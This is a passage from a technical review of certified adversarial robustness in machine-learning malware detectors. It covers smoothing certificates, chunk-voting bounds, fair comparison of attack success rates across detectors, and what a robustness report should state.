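The alarm stands as long as this is at least one half. With p = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, r can be as high as 138. The median certificate in the experiments was 137 bytes, almost the maximum for this setting. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688, but accuracy on unaltered files fell from 96.5% to 83.7%. The same network without smoothing reached 98.9%. Requiring fewer malicious votes for an alarm raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy.

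The guarantee covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector, and the defender doesn't have to list the possible changes beforehand. It also covers files that would no longer run, so it may understate the real protection. It holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample of copies.

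The certificate covers only small changes. For the median file, 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the length. Huang and colleagues argue that small edits still matter, because 83% of the matches they got from a set of industry signature rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But when they ran six published attacks without limiting the size of the changes, four produced files well outside the certified distance. The smoothed detector was the most resistant to four of the six attacks, but the certificate can't explain its success against changes larger than the certified size.

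### Certificates from votes over chunks

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, removed the randomness. Their detector cuts a file into chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk separately and goes with the majority. An attacker who inserts one block of b bytes can affect at most

Δ = ⌈b / z⌉ + 1

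chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm is certain to stand if the malicious chunks outnumber the harmless ones by at least Δ. If the attacker overwrites existing bytes, the lead must be at least 2Δ, because each overwritten chunk can cost a malicious vote and add a harmless one. The detector also pads each part of the file to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion in the middle doesn't shift everything after it.

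Suppose a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 90 look malicious and 10 harmless, a lead of 80. Inserting up to 79 chunks (about 40 KB) or overwriting up to 39 (about 20 KB) cannot hide the file. Both limits are far above 137 bytes, and the guarantee is certain.

The table shows the share of files that one of their detectors classified correctly with a guarantee, depending on the size of the attacker's content relative to the original file.

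| Size of attacker's content | Inserted | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.1% | – |
| 100% | 0% | – |

The fall to zero follows from the voting rule. An attacker who adds as much harmless-looking content as the file already contains may tie or win the vote, even if every original chunk looks malicious. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their test with very large additions, detection fell sharply once the additions matched the file's size. They reply that their defence at least forces attackers to add that much, whereas a few hundred bytes could defeat other detectors. Against a combination of several attacks, one of their chunk-voting detectors caught 85.2% of the malware, compared with 33.0% for the undefended network.

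The value of this depends on whether a larger file is a burden to the attacker, and for most malware it probably isn't. EXE-Bench, which Gibert also co-led, included attacks that added megabytes. Chunk voting lowered the 100 KB network's robustness score from 0.79 to 0.58, apparently because many chunks now held content from harmless programs and were classified as harmless. It raised the scores of two networks that had almost no robustness, from 0.01 to 0.19 and from 0.06 to 0.15. The certifiable detectors also had an easier test than the others. They faced only files altered to fool other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time.

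A certificate can also cover changes to the feature vector instead of the file. The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. It blanks out a random fifth of the groups, adds noise to some of the remaining features, and takes a vote over 50 such copies. The certificate covers changes up to a certain distance in feature space. But one edit to a program can change many features at once, so that distance doesn't show how much an attacker could change the program before the certificate stops applying.

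A monotonic detector withstands additions of any size but may fail when the attacker removes or disguises a single feature. Smoothing protects against any kind of change, including removal, but only up to a size limit, so a large addition can defeat a smoothed detector. Neither guarantee is very useful to a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is likely to remove or disguise features or to make large additions.

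### Comparing detectors on the same malware

Comparisons can also go wrong when attack success rates cover different sets of malware, as in the study by Li and colleagues (April 2026). They tested nine versions of their monthly updated detector, one undefended and eight hardened, over five months and at false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They set each version's threshold separately on the same harmless files, so each version caught different malware. An attack success rate counts only the malware that a detector caught before the attack.

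Comparing attack success rates can mislead when each detector is tested only on the programs it catches. In an invented example, detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious programs, and an attack gets 180 of those past it, a success rate of 20%. Detector B catches only the 300 most blatant programs, and the attack gets 30 past it, a rate of 10%. B looks twice as robust, but if A also catches those 300 and the attack gets only 15 of them past it, the attack's success rate against A on the same programs is 5%, half its rate against B.

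Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the programs that all nine versions had caught at the given false-alarm rate. This makes the comparison fair but leaves few programs. For September 2024, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the common set contained 54 of that month's 1,337 malicious files in the dataset. The largest common set had 541. One more evasion among 54 programs raises the success rate by almost two percentage points. The version that caught the least malware, 31.3% on average, limits the set for all the others, so dropping it would change every figure. And because only the malware that is easiest to detect remains, the success rates probably understate what attackers could do with the rest.

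The attack on actual programs succeeded against the undefended version of Li and colleagues' image-based detector only 12.9% of the time. To check their setup, they ran the same attack on a raw-byte network, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They believe the image-based detector is insensitive to small local changes. The attack could also enlarge a file by no more than 5%, so the low rate was measured under a strict limit. They didn't report results for a higher one.

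Testers can avoid the shrinking common set by counting all the malware, including programs the detector missed before the attack. The competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won counted this way. For entrants that met its limit on false alarms, the organisers measured the share of malware each detector caught when the attacker could change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features. In the invented example, A still catches 720 of 1,000 programs after the attack, and B catches only 270. This measure mixes robustness with ordinary detection, but readers can separate them using the result for zero changes.

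### What a robustness report should state

These studies suggest a short list of things that readers need in order to interpret a robustness figure.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The kinds of change the attacker could make, and those the testers excluded | A guarantee against additions doesn't cover removals |
| Budget | Results at several sizes, including no limit | A detector hardened against small changes may fail against larger ones |
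| Threshold | The false-alarm rate, and the share of unaltered malware caught | A detector can look robust because it flags too much or catches only blatant malware |
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker had the model, its scores or only its verdicts, and how many attempts | Files altered to fool one detector often fail against another |
| Functionality test | The test, the number of runs and the share of programs that passed | Weak tests inflate success rates, as the *DroidBreaker* audit found |
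| Corrected success rate | The share of detected malware that evaded and still worked | Broken programs harm nobody |

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set a good example for reporting the budget by giving the success rate at each limit on the number of changed features, along with the median size of the successful changes. Studies should add a lower bound on the score in feature space when they can compute one, because the bound also covers edits that no tester has tried.

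A complete report can be short. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of harmless files and catches 820 of 1,000 malicious programs. The attacker has a copy of the model and can add content but not remove any. With additions of up to 10% of the file's size, 60 of the 820 programs evade the detector, and with no limit, 300 do. The testers run each of the 300 five times alongside its original, and 240 behave as before. Counting only those 240, the success rate without a limit is 240 ÷ 820, or about 29%. The detector also missed 180 programs before any attack, so 420 of the 1,000 can get through in working order.

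EXE-Bench reports much of this information, including the budgets, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. It sets the threshold for ordinary detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the certifiable ones use a plain majority vote, so their false-alarm rates vary. Ponte and colleagues left out compressed and encrypted programs because altering them might corrupt them. For the rest, they rely on the design of the attacks to keep the malware working. Any broken file that got past a detector would count as a successful attack and make the detector's robustness score too low.
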